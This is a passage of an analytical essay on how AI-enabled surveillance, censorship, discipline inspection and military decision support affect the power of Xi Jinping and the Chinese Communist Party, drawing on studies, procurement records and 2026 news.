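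Some of the old obstacles remain. *数智赋能纪检监察监督的现实困境与优化路径*, a 2026 study of the practical difficulties of digital inspection, finds that barriers between organisations get worse when digital rules are in tension with how those organisations work in practice. Yang Weidong, a law professor in Beijing, wants inspectors to strictly follow the law on personal information and to have clear limits on what they may use. It is hard to see who would enforce those limits, because the courts answer to the Party.

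A June 2026 article on the Marxism Research Network argued that developers should build the Party's political requirements into the rules these systems use to decide which data to examine and when to raise an alarm. A system built that way could look for disloyalty as well as stolen money.

### Who gains from watching officials

Xi won his dominance mainly through appointments and investigations, before modern language models existed, and he has little resistance left to remove at the top. AI could help him more in the counties, where officials still evade his policies. Ajirotutu and colleagues describe Chinese politics as a contest between the "man" at the top and the "machine" beneath him. AI would let the leader check officials' reports without relying on those officials. It could also stop senior officials from acting together, which Escribà-Folch and Timoneda identify as the condition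 for removing a dictator.

Another view is that AI strengthens the Party as an organisation, whoever leads it. The Party would be stronger if its officials stole less and it knew more about them, and the next general secretary would inherit the databases. In *The Sword That Cuts Inward*, Xiong goes further and argues that Zhejiang's system exists to constrain people with power, not ordinary citizens. This fairly describes the Feng case, but the system constrains only officials who rank below the people in charge of it. No published case involves an alert about a sitting member of the Standing Committee, and no independent court or newspaper could investigate such an alert.

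The people who run the systems might also gain leverage over the leader. Suppose software screens 100,000 officials, of whom 2,000 are stealing. If it flags 90 percent of the thieves and 1 percent of the honest officials, it will produce 1,800 correct alerts and 980 false ones. Inspectors with time for 500 investigations must choose among 2,780 names. Whoever makes that choice can protect friends, ruin rivals and decide which names the leader sees. The "Zero Trust" researchers wanted superiors to warn officials privately at an early stage, which would create another source of leverage because the officials warned would owe someone a favour.

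China's leaders have reason to take this danger seriously. Zhou Yongkang, who ran domestic security until 2012, helped make Bo Xilai a serious competitor to Xi. The Ministry of State Security was decentralised for much of its history, and Ajirotutu and colleagues think earlier leaders picked its chiefs partly to keep it weak. Xi now sometimes sends written instructions to meetings he would once have chaired. This makes him more dependent on whoever prepares his papers, which fits Niu's argument about filtered documents.

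A leader can protect himself by giving rival agencies separate systems and comparing their results. But separate systems miss connections that a joint one would find, and the October resolution encourages agencies to pool their information. He can also dismiss an agency head before that person builds a following, if he learns of the problem in time.

The published evidence best fits the view that AI strengthens the Party as a whole, since catching false pension claims does little for Xi in particular. AI also strengthens Xi while he controls the discipline commission, and outsiders can't easily separate the two effects while he dominates the Party. The Party has not published who is allowed to search a Politburo member's records, which would be the most informative detail.

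### Succession

The Party charter designates no successor if a general secretary dies. Under the state constitution, the vice-president would become president but not take over the Party or the army. The next Party congress will meet in the second half of 2027, when Xi will be 74, and most observers expect him to take a fourth term as General Secretary. He has no heir apparent, according to 14ymedio's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026). In 2017 he ended the practice of promoting one, according to GIS Reports' *Xi’s power consolidation and military calculus*.

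Asia Society's *Xi Jinping's Succession Dilemma* predicts that Xi will probably rule until he dies and is unlikely to choose a successor far in advance. An heir would attract officials planning for the next leader. Being the heir has also been dangerous. Mao turned on two presumed successors, Liu Shaoqi and Lin Biao, and Deng later removed Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang. Close monitoring might make it safer for a leader to name an heir, because he could watch the heir's contacts, but it would also make being the heir less attractive.

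Much of what circulates about Xi's position is rumour. In September 2022 social media users claimed that a coup had removed him, and a month later he took his third term. In 2025 people repeatedly claimed that he was losing power. Ajirotutu and colleagues judged most of these claims provably false. For example, his prominence in the central media had not declined, contrary to what some people said. A rumour that his wife had joined a military committee that assesses officers remains unconfirmed. Ajirotutu and colleagues do not rule out a realignment among senior leaders, and they expect the unresolved succession to weaken Xi over time.

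If Xi died suddenly, whoever controlled the discipline files would know which of the other leaders were vulnerable. A Soviet precedent suggests that this might not be enough to take power. When Stalin died in March 1953, Lavrentiy Beria took charge of the combined police and security ministry, which had files on everyone in the leadership. His colleagues were frightened enough to act together, and in June they had army officers arrest him. He was executed before the end of the year.

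## AI and the Party's control of Chinese society

Discipline inspectors watch officials, while police, censors and prosecutors deal with the rest of China's 1.4 billion people. Researchers know more about how the police use AI than how the inspectors use it, because local governments publish many of their purchases.

### Cameras and police platforms

Facial recognition software turns a face into numbers and compares them with the numbers for known people's faces. Police need to hear about a match in time to act on it, so Chinese cities have built "city brains", platforms that combine cameras, sensors and government records. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes the one in Pudong, a district of Shanghai. The Pudong platform tracks 150 "vital signs", such as emergency calls and the number of visitors to parks. Western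 media reported in 2021 that it could draw on at least 290,000 cameras.

In 2023 Zhangjiang, a town in Pudong, ordered software to detect illegally parked vehicles and to raise an alarm when a crowd gathered. The system can pass these alarms up to the district. Officials can therefore justify it as parking enforcement and also use it to learn of a protest within minutes of its start.

In 2020 a police newspaper reported that Hangzhou's platform recognised a fugitive in the street and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. Hangzhou added a DeepSeek language model to its city brain in February 2025, and many local police forces announced similar steps that year, for tasks such as assessing risks and dispatching officers. Ryan and colleagues thought these uses were still at an early stage. According to AsiaNews' *Beijing is testing algorithms to 'prevent' social unrest* (2026), police in Fujian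 province have patented a system to detect "potential mass incidents" from sound sensors, cameras and official reports, though the patent doesn't show that the system works.

The government watches some regions much more closely than others. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) found that local police bureaus buy most of the surveillance equipment in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and that their purchases increasingly include AI that identifies people by their faces or other physical traits. The study draws on more than 300,000 procurement records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). In November 2026 Hong Kong's police switched on facial recognition across their camera network. They say that officers will review every match and that they will keep personal data for no more than six months, according to *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance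 camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

### Social credit is not a single score

China has no national social credit score for individuals, though many people outside the country believe that the government gives every citizen a score that rises and falls with their behaviour. Even *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) cites social credit as an AI surveillance system used for "behavioral scoring". The term "social credit" covers several separate things, including the central bank's records of loans, regulators' ratings of companies, and blacklists.

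The courts run the best-known blacklist, for people who don't comply with a judgment, such as an order to pay a debt. People on the list can't buy plane or high-speed train tickets until the court removes them. A few cities have tried scoring their residents. Rongcheng, in Shandong province, started its residents on 1,000 points and adjusted the total for things like volunteering and traffic offences. Most of this depends on lists and paperwork rather than AI.

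The blacklists can still hurt critics of the government. In 2017, the journalist Liu Hu couldn't buy a plane ticket because a court had blacklisted him after he lost a defamation case. But the police platforms would help a leader find and punish opponents much more than social credit would.

### Censorship and propaganda

Chinese law makes internet companies responsible for censoring their own users. The companies once relied on human reviewers, but by 2023 China had more than a billion internet users, who posted too much for people to check by hand. Now an AI system scans each post, blocks what it recognises as forbidden and sends unclear cases to a person. Ryan and colleagues studied more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that companies still want people who can interpret satire, coded language and sudden changes in what is politically sensitive.

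Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, also gives users risk scores and penalizes repeat offenders more heavily. It sells its censorship tools to other companies, which can use them to scan workplace group chats. Since 2022, Chinese rules have also required recommendation algorithms to promote "mainstream values", so companies have to choose which content to promote as well as which to remove.

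The best-known case of automated propaganda involves GoLaxy, a Beijing company. A research institute under the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it in 2010. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) describes nearly 400 pages of GoLaxy's internal documents. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the documents show the company collecting social media posts, building profiles of the people who wrote them and using AI personas to engage with those people.

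The AI Incident Database (2025) lists three reported campaigns by the company GoLaxy. In 2020 GoLaxy tracked 180,000 Twitter accounts in Hong Kong to counter opposition to the new national security law. It later used fake Facebook accounts to praise China's zero-Covid policy, and before Taiwan's January 2024 election it recommended messages to weaken the ruling party. GoLaxy denies any affiliation with a government agency, according to The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025). Defense One (2025) noted that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control, although researchers said the documents indicate that GoLaxy worked for senior intelligence, Party and military bodies.

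*Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes GoLaxy as part of a large, competitive industry that sells mostly to Chinese government offices. The industry's fully autonomous systems still seem to be mostly in testing, and most of its products help human commentators work faster. The Party has plenty of commentators at home, including 20 million part-time volunteers organised by the Communist Youth League. AI may therefore add more to propaganda abroad, where the Party lacks people who speak the right languages, than to propaganda inside China.

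### Courts and prosecutors

Shanghai's "206 System", launched in 2019, shares data on criminal cases between police, prosecutors and courts. It checks whether the evidence is complete and whether a suspect meets the conditions for arrest, then estimates how dangerous the suspect is. Two academics who were allowed to study the system, cited by Ryan and colleagues, found that it used more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history, and that prosecutors told defendants only its final recommendation.

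A newer Shanghai system checks the prosecutors too. Prosecutors must explain their reasons and complete an approval form for a superior if they want to drop a case the system recommends prosecuting, or if they prefer probation when it recommends prison. In both of these published examples, the prosecutor wants to be more lenient than the system. The rule could discourage prosecutors from quietly using the discretion that sometimes protects people from a harsh state.

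In 2022 the Supreme People's Court told every court in China to develop an AI system by 2025, but stressed that AI would only assist and never decide a case. The courts have ordinary reasons to want this help, because their backlogs are large and their sentences have varied widely. But the state controlled the outcome of criminal cases before it had this software, so the courts had little independence for AI to remove. They acquitted only 418 people in 2024.

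The larger danger is that one system's mistakes will pass into the next. In Xinjiang, where the state detained Uyghurs on a huge scale, early versions of a police platform wrongly classed some people as high risk because of technical errors. Ryan and colleagues write that police had orders to follow the platform without question. iFlyTek, which built the 206 System, also sells technology for surveillance, policing and prisons, which makes these systems easier to connect.

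### Whether the tools reduce protest

The best evidence that police AI reduces unrest is *AI-tocracy*, a study of facial recognition in China by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They used a global database of news reports to count 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police or other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies.

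"AI-tocracy" shows that unrest leads Chinese police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This makes it harder to measure whether the AI works, because the places with the most unrest buy the most AI. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as if AI causes unrest.

To get around this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. When there is unrest somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and visibility help predict whether it will also break out in a particular prefecture. Officials can't control the weather, so the researchers could compare how prefectures with more and less police AI responded to similar conditions. In simplified form, they estimated:

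unrest = *a* × weather + *b* × (weather × police AI) + other factors

Here "weather" measures how far conditions favour unrest, and every quantity is in standard deviations from its average. In the baseline estimate, *a* was about 0.92 and *b* about −0.23. This means that weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 where police had an average amount of AI, but by only 0.69, a quarter less, where they had one standard deviation more. AI and high-resolution cameras together reduced the effect of weather by more than half, while cameras alone had no such effect. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which suggests that the result does not simply reflect better-run local governments.

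The estimate of *b* is not very precise. In two of the four versions of the calculation, it is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than researchers normally use. The data also come from news reports, so a protest the police kept out of the news would look like one they had prevented. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest. They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

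The systems have become much more capable since then, but the newer research mostly covers which systems the state buys and how they work. Neither Kondi nor Ryan and colleagues measure whether protests fall as a result. Protests have continued, and Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor has recorded thousands since 2022, many over unpaid wages or unfinished housing.

### How fear corrupts the data

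The main argument against AI as a tool of control is that frightened people stop producing the information it needs. Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. A model learns to recognise dissent by training on examples of it. If people expect punishment, they say nothing or use coded language, so more repression gives the model less to learn from and makes it worse at recognising dissent.

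Yang studied 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, using a real company's model for rating how politically sensitive a post is. He found that self-censorship can seriously bias AI trained for censorship, according to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023). In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang notes that data from freer countries can help the censors. But *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) points out that people on X write about politics differently from people on Weibo, and that adding such data did not make up for the bias in academic simulations.

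Today's language models are much better at working out an unfamiliar pun from its context, so this is probably a smaller problem for censorship than it was in 2023. It is still a serious problem for a ruler who wants to know what the public thinks, because even a perfect model can't read opinions that people decided not to write down. Yang argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that more data and computing power will not solve it.

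Local officials have a reason to hide public anger, just as they have a reason to falsify the economic statistics that *Juking the Stats* examines. Ohlberg describes a 2016 directive that made government units at every level responsible for responding to online outrage. Officials' careers suffer if the outrage gets out of hand. Many officials now buy software that warns them when criticism starts to spread. A county government can use this warning to fix the problem or to silence the complaint before Beijing hears about it.

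### What sensors can and can't replace

One reply is that the state no longer needs people to speak honestly, because it can watch what they do. Geedge Networks, which makes a commercial version of China's internet firewall, has explored this approach. Benson and Goldstein analysed a leak of its internal documents from 2025 and found that the company's researchers wanted to use language models to combine people's location histories, social ties and browsing into profiles of "harmful" individuals and predict what they would do next. Purchase records could add to such profiles, since most people in Chinese cities pay by phone.

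Suppose a factory closes without paying its 3,000 workers. Phone locations show that 300 of them meet at the gate every morning, and ticket sales show that 40 have booked trains to the provincial capital. Police could stop those 40 at the station without reading any messages. But China's leader could not tell from this data whether the other workers blamed the factory's owner, the county government or him.

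People can also change what they do, for example by leaving their phones at home. Unusual behaviour often has an innocent explanation. Human Rights Watch found in 2019 that the police platform in Xinjiang flagged people who used an unusual amount of electricity, and some of them were presumably running a new heater.

Better software would reduce such errors, but Lian argues in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that it can't remove the trade-off behind them, which he calls "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". In a hypothetical city of ten million people, 1,000 would organise a protest if they could. A sensitive system might identify 900 of them but also flag 100,000 harmless people, many of whom would resent a visit from the police. A more cautious one might flag only 5,000 harmless people but miss 600 of the organisers.

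The data problem limits a ruler's understanding of public opinion more than his power to break up gatherings. The facial recognition in Beraja and colleagues' study seems to have reduced unrest even though police could not use it to learn what anyone thought. A government that relies on such tools can handle many small protests and still misjudge how angry the public is.

### Fragmentation, cost and privacy law

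China's surveillance is less unified than it looks from outside. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed about 76,000 procurement notices and found that coordination between systems was "partial at best". City brains are partly an attempt to fix this, but local governments still buy from many companies. This fragmentation gives citizens only limited protection, and Sania and colleagues point out that it also spreads responsibility among so many bodies that nobody answers for mistakes.

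Domestic security is also expensive. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on it in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion. It is unclear whether AI has reduced the total. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition, but the state must also pay for computing power. In 2024, when US export controls restricted China's access to advanced chips, Geedge's researchers complained of "GPU limitations" and turned to older methods that needed less computing. The United States has since approved sales of some better chips to vetted Chinese customers. Beijing blocked the first orders because it wanted to encourage domestic production, but Benson and Goldstein expect the shortage to ease whether China imports chips or makes its own.

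China's 2021 privacy law protects people from companies much better than from the police. Regulators can fine a company up to 5 percent of its annual revenue, and in 2022 they fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan under this and other data laws. The law also covers government bodies, but they don't need consent to use personal data for their legal duties, and it allows cameras in public places for public security. If an agency breaks the law, the usual remedy is an order from its superiors to correct the problem.

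Officials can misuse these systems for their own ends, which sometimes embarrasses the central government. In June 2022, customers of several failing rural banks travelled to Zhengzhou to protest and demand their savings. Local officials turned the customers' Covid health codes red, which barred them from public transport and most buildings. The public was furious, and the city punished five officials.

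### The 2022 protests

In November 2022 a fire killed ten people in an apartment block in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, where residents had spent months under Covid restrictions. Many Chinese people believed the restrictions had stopped the victims from escaping, though officials denied this. Protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities within days. Protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no words to block, and some in Shanghai called for Xi to step down.

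Surveillance did not prevent the protests, but it helped the police afterwards. Ryan and colleagues write that the authorities tracked down even protesters who had covered their faces and never dealt with an officer, then visited them at home and warned them not to protest again. On 7 December the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions. The protests were probably only one reason, because the virus was already spreading out of control and the economy was suffering.

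The protests were unusual because lockdowns had given people all over the country the same grievance at the same time. Beraja and colleagues mostly measured local disputes, which police can deal with one by one, so their results are weak evidence of how well the same tools would work in a national crisis.

### What the leader gains personally

Like the systems for watching officials, most of these tools would work just as well for Xi's successor. But a few of their benefits go to the leader and not to his colleagues.

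Censorship protects Xi's image in particular. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. Law describes a WeChat user who joked to a colleague about Xi and immortality. The message vanished from the user's phone, and the colleague never received it. Censors can also stop an ambitious politician from building a public following. Preventing this matters more to a leader with rivals than to the Party.

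Preventing protests may also protect a Chinese leader from his colleagues. Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang both lost their posts after other leaders accused them of handling student protests too softly. Large protests can show members of the elite that a leader is vulnerable and give them a reason to act together. However, a leader who doesn't know how unpopular he is may be more likely to provoke a large protest.

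With AI, a Chinese leader may also need fewer people to use force for him. In 1989 the protests in Beijing grew until the Party's leaders called in the army to clear the streets. If local police can break up protests while they are still small, a leader has less reason to depend on his generals.

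## Military command in China

A Chinese leader with effective police may go years without calling on the People's Liberation Army (PLA), but he can never ignore it. The PLA has about two million troops, and no other group in China could so easily remove him by force. The Party has therefore spent decades making sure that no general can use those troops without its approval.

### Commissars, committees and rival forces

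Every major PLA unit has two heads of equal standing, a commander and a political commissar. The commander directs operations. The commissar enforces Party discipline, oversees political education and can co-sign the commander's orders. Neither is supposed to decide major questions alone, because that is the job of a Party committee inside the unit. Party doctrine calls this "collective leadership", as The Strategist's *How China commands its ‘people’s army’* explains. The commissar is usually the committee's secretary and the commander its deputy secretary. In an emergency, the commander can act first and report to the committee afterwards.

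These rules make a coup hard to organise. A general who wanted to march on Beijing would first have to win over his commissar and much of his committee, any of whom could report him. The emergency exception is a weak point, since plotters could falsely claim an emergency. But they would still face the coordination problem that Singh describes, and every commander works beside an official whose job is to notice disloyalty.

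The same arrangement helps the Party get an order carried out when a commander refuses it. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army into Beijing against the protesters. His superiors replaced him, his troops went in anyway, and he went to prison.

The Party also relies on counterbalancing, which means dividing armed force among rival organisations so that none can seize power alone. The People's Armed Police has hundreds of thousands of members and guards many government sites. It is too lightly armed to defeat an army corps, but it could hold buildings and streets while other units chose sides. The Ministry of Public Security runs the ordinary police, and the Ministry of State Security runs civilian intelligence. Both are outside the military chain of command, so they can warn the leader about a plot without going through a general.

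The Central Military Commission now has sole command of the armed police, so no premier, provincial leader or security chief can use them against China's top leader. But the armed police and the army also share a headquarters, which makes them less independent as counterweights to each other than they were.

Separate units guard the leaders, and guards can change sides. In October 1976, a month after Mao died, the leadership's own guard unit arrested his widow and three of her allies, all four of them Politburo members, on the orders of other leaders.

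### The Chairman Responsibility System

The chairman has personal authority over the army, rather than sharing it with a collective leadership, under a principle called the Chairman Responsibility System. Snape's *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* describes how Xi has developed this principle into a detailed set of rules since 2012.

Some of the rules closed gaps in the law. China has two Central Military Commissions, one for the Party and one for the state. They normally have the same members, but the legislature confirms the state commission four to six months after the Party chooses its own. The state constitution has given the chairman overall responsibility since 1982, but the Party charter did not mention this arrangement until 2017. If a crisis had occurred between the two appointments, officers might have had to choose between an outgoing state chairman and a new Party one.

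Other rules limit the chairman's deputies. The chairman must approve troop operations and senior appointments, and sign every document issued in the commission's name. The vice-chairmen only "assist" him. They need his approval of the agenda to hold a commission meeting, and his signature to leave Beijing to inspect troops, which makes it hard for them to build a following in the provinces. Units must ask for instructions on major matters and then report what they did, and inspectors check on them. Xi also disbanded the four general departments, whose chiefs had been powerful enough to ignore orders from the central leadership, and took personal charge of the joint operations centre. He can now send orders more directly to the five theatre commands, the regional headquarters that would direct the fighting in a war.

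The system also ended the arrangement that had limited general secretaries most. According to Snape, for more than a third of the time between 1981 and 2012, one man led the Party while another chaired the commission. In 1989 the general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, opposed martial law, but Deng Xiaoping chaired the commission and the troops went in. Jiang Zemin kept the chairmanship from 2002 to 2004, though he was no longer a member of the Central Committee. Under Xi's doctrine, the general secretary should always also be chairman, so no second leader can speak for the Party to the army. Mulvenon, writing about the 2017 Party congress, already saw a "personalization of Xi's command".

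Commissars, committees and rival forces restrain generals and protect the chairman. None of them can veto his orders, and he can dismiss the people who run them. They are loyal to the Party, so they might split if its leaders split. Until then, they work for whoever leads it.

The restraints that remain on the chairman are mostly informal. He needs officers who understand war, and some of them have had enough standing to tell him that a plan would fail. Many analysts also assume a tacit bargain in which the Party leaves the army some autonomy, as Saunders (2026) notes in *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*. If there was such a bargain, the events of 2026 put it in doubt.

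### The purge of the high command

On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the commission and a Politburo member, and Liu Zhenli, who headed the department that plans operations. The same day, an editorial in the PLA Daily, the commission's newspaper, accused them of "seriously trampling on and harming the Chairman Responsibility System". Jaehwan Lim (2026) writes in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that they were the last two men at the top of the army with substantial operational experience.

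The formal steps took nine months. On 28 August the two men lost their seats on the state commission, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). On 21 September the Politburo expelled them from the Party. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) lists the official findings, including forming cliques, disloyalty, and taking huge bribes for promotions. Their cases then went to military prosecutors, and the Central Committee confirmed the expulsions in October.

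Nobody outside the leadership knows the real reason. The official account may be partly true, since many officers purged earlier worked in areas prone to corruption, such as procurement. Lim mentions another theory, that both men clashed with Xi over how fast the army could modernise. CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, a collection of essays that draws on a new database of the purges, calls its contributors' understanding "at best partial".

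The Central Military Commission is supposed to have seven members. Five of the six officers whom Xi appointed to it in 2022 no longer serve on it, leaving only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline official who has never commanded troops in the field. The October plenum raised Zhang to the Politburo, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026), but did not fill the commission's five empty seats.

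Lim pointed out in August that one plenum would be enough to fill those seats. He suggested that Xi either accepts less readiness for war in exchange for loyalty, or thinks the commission no longer matters much because authority now runs through him and his staff. Xi has since let a plenum pass without filling the seats, which makes both explanations look stronger. He may instead be waiting for the 2027 Party congress, when the Party would normally choose a new commission.

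He has started to rebuild the level below. In July he promoted two officers to full general. Xinhua's *Xi presents orders to promote two military officers to rank of general* (2026) reported the ceremony in one sentence and did not name the officers. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported that by August new full generals led some key commands, but many other senior posts seemed to have acting or unconfirmed holders. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the key posts had permanent holders. The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) reported that in November observers identified new theatre commanders from insignia and seating at a meeting in Beijing.

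In the short run these purges probably make Xi safer from a coup. Plotters need to trust one another, and Christopher Nye, whom Lim cites, argues that the purges are destroying the army's informal networks and leaving its officers isolated. But the purges also mean that fewer people will tell Xi he is wrong. The Jamestown Foundation's *Elite Fragmentation and Anxiety in the PLA* predicts that senior officers will censor themselves more and obey more blindly, and that Xi will value loyalty over competence when he fills the empty posts.

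### Whether AI could stand in for officers

The PLA lacked experience even before the purges, because it has not fought a major war since 1979. *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026) suggests that it may use AI decision-support systems as alternatives to its "weak, inexperienced officer corps". These systems gather information, predict what an enemy will do and recommend a response. If they worked well, a leader who replaced experienced planners with obedient officers would weaken the PLA less.

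The evidence for this substitution thesis comes from what the PLA has tried to buy. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some were for systems that would use news, social media and business data to predict unrest and political tension. Others were for help allocating resources and setting military objectives. One was for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a later request for a command system, built on a DeepSeek model, for groups of unmanned vehicles.

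These documents show that the army is interested in decision support across many kinds of operations, but not that it uses any of the systems. Many budgets were small, suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver, and no request was for a major weapon. The documents do not include classified purchases.

The requests for bids are weaker evidence of why the army wants these systems, because they describe a product and seldom include the buyer's opinion of its own officers. The claim that the PLA distrusts its officers is Probasco and colleagues' interpretation, based partly on other research about the PLA. The United States buys similar tools, such as the Maven targeting system, and few people would conclude from this that it distrusts its generals.

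By distrust, Probasco and colleagues mainly mean that leaders doubt their officers' skill. Xi's purges suggest that he also doubts their loyalty. Decision support does much less about that, because it might improve a general's plan but can't stop him from disobeying. One group of requests comes closer to the loyalty problem. The army wanted to monitor mobile phones and produce "scoring of and early warning about personnel", based on things like visits to gambling and loan sites. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the people to be scored were soldiers or someone else.

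### Lim's study of the PLA Daily

If the army had accepted the substitution thesis, one might expect its newspaper to prepare officers for it. Lim tested this with more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. He searched the full text for Chinese terms related to AI, command and Party control, which left about 57,000 articles, and sorted these by theme using combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. He counted an article as asserting the commander's final authority if it explicitly gave a human the last decision or the responsibility for it, with wording such as "the commander decides".

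The number of such articles rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The articles argue that AI can sort data and suggest options, but that only a human can bear the responsibility for war. They allow machines some independence. Chinese doctrine, like Western doctrine, distinguishes between a person who approves each action, one who supervises and can step in, and one who is out of the loop. Commanders may delegate limited tasks as long as they can still intervene, a condition about as open to interpretation as the Pentagon's directive.

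The PLA Daily's writers assert the commander's authority more often mainly because they write about AI more often. The number of articles mentioning AI grew from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so the share asserting that authority rose only from about 5 percent to 6 percent. Articles on both AI and command roughly tripled, which accounts for most of the increase in these assertions. The more useful finding is that the writers have not dropped this old position as enthusiasm for AI has grown.

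Lim found that the newspaper's articles defend human command in operational terms more than twenty times as often as in terms of Party control. He warns that the two overlap in China, because a writer who defends the commander's role may also be defending officers against political interference. He also cautions that keyword counts measure how often the newspaper uses certain language, not what each article means. Because the newspaper prints only what the institution authorises, the counts can't show what officers privately think.

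He concludes that the leadership is imposing substitution on an army that officially rejects it. That goes too far, because Xi chairs the commission that owns the newspaper, and its writers would probably praise machine command if he wanted them to. The doctrine also does not specify which human commander should decide. A system that sent every important choice up to Xi would keep a human in charge but still take authority away from the generals. Small Wars Journal (2026) finds a tendency in this direction. PLA analysts know that their centralised command depends on vulnerable communications, but seem to prefer giving senior officers a better view of the battlefield over letting junior officers make more decisions.

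### How fear gets into military data

A leader who wants AI to replace experienced advisers also has to give it accurate information, and purges make this harder. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear will hesitate to report that his unit is unfit for war. If he exaggerates its readiness, his figures enter the database used to train the decision-support system and to inform it about the current situation. The commission clearly knows about false reporting, since the disciplinary rules it issued at the end of 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results".

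Suppose that twenty brigades have 100 armoured vehicles each and 70 percent of them work, but every brigade reports 90 percent. A planning system will count 1,800 working vehicles when there are only 1,400, so it will recommend going ahead with an operation that needs 1,600. A more intelligent model with the same data would make the same mistake. Honest errors in both directions would mostly cancel out, but these brigades all overstate their figures because they fear the same punishment. An old general might have doubted the figures because he remembered inflating his own.

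Systems that rely on sensors are less exposed to inflated readiness reports. A model that tracks submarines learns from sonar, and one that finds targets learns mainly from images. But an enemy can deceive these systems, and *China’s AI Arsenal* notes that the PLA lacks much of the combat data it would need to train them. Lim thinks the problem of false reporting is worst in the systems that are supposed to make up for weak commanders, because these draw on readiness, logistics and personnel records. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) makes the broader argument that politically filtered intelligence could convince China's leaders that they would win a war over Taiwan.

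Lim looked for signs that the army discusses whether officers under political pressure might corrupt its AI. Some 340 articles connect AI with the quality of its data, and mentions of data fabrication rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 24 in the first half of 2026, but none of the articles raises this possibility. The commission's newspaper could hardly blame Xi's campaign, so officers may understand the problem but be unable to write about it. Lim argues that even this does harm, because an army can't openly debate a problem or train against it if nobody is allowed to mention it.

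AI could also catch some of the lies. Software could compare a brigade's claims with its fuel use, spare parts orders and engine readings, just as it could check which coal mines had really closed. In the example, the software would flag vehicles that had never burned any fuel. Snape's account of the Chairman Responsibility System includes reporting channels meant to bring the chairman verified information, and automatic checks would fit easily into them. But the same frightened officers install and maintain many of the instruments, and could tamper with them. Data on loyalty would be less reliable than data on vehicles, because no instrument measures a general's private opinion of Xi.

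### Would automated forces protect a leader from his generals?

Even with AI decision support, soldiers still have to carry out the orders. Forces that needed few soldiers would protect a leader more. Suppose the units around Beijing consisted mostly of drones and robotic vehicles that moved only with the chairman's authorisation. A theatre commander who wanted to seize the capital could not use them, however many officers he had persuaded. If the chairman ordered them against a crowd, there would be no general like Xu Qinxian to refuse. China has no such force yet and still relies mostly on human troops. None of the 9,000 requests is proof that its military is using even the decision-support tools.

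Such a force would still depend on the technical officers who managed the authorisation system, wrote the updates and kept the networks working. A few of them might be able to disable the drones at a critical moment, or make them accept someone else's orders. A traditional coup requires more people, which makes it harder to keep secret. If each person who learns of a plot has an independent 20 percent chance of reporting it, a plot involving twenty officers has about a 1 percent chance of staying secret (0.8^20), compared with 51 percent for one involving three engineers (0.8^3).

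The Party's usual controls would work badly on these people. A commissar understands an order to march on Beijing, but he probably can't read a software update, so he could co-sign one without realising what it did. A small group is easier to watch, but inspectors would need their own engineers to tell them what to look for.

Technical officers would have trouble using this power by themselves. They have no following in the army and no standing in the Party, so after a successful betrayal they would need somebody whom others would obey. The more plausible danger is an alliance between a few engineers and a general or a rival member of the Politburo. The general or politician would need the right engineers and enough human officers willing to wait and see, but would no longer have to win over a whole army corps.

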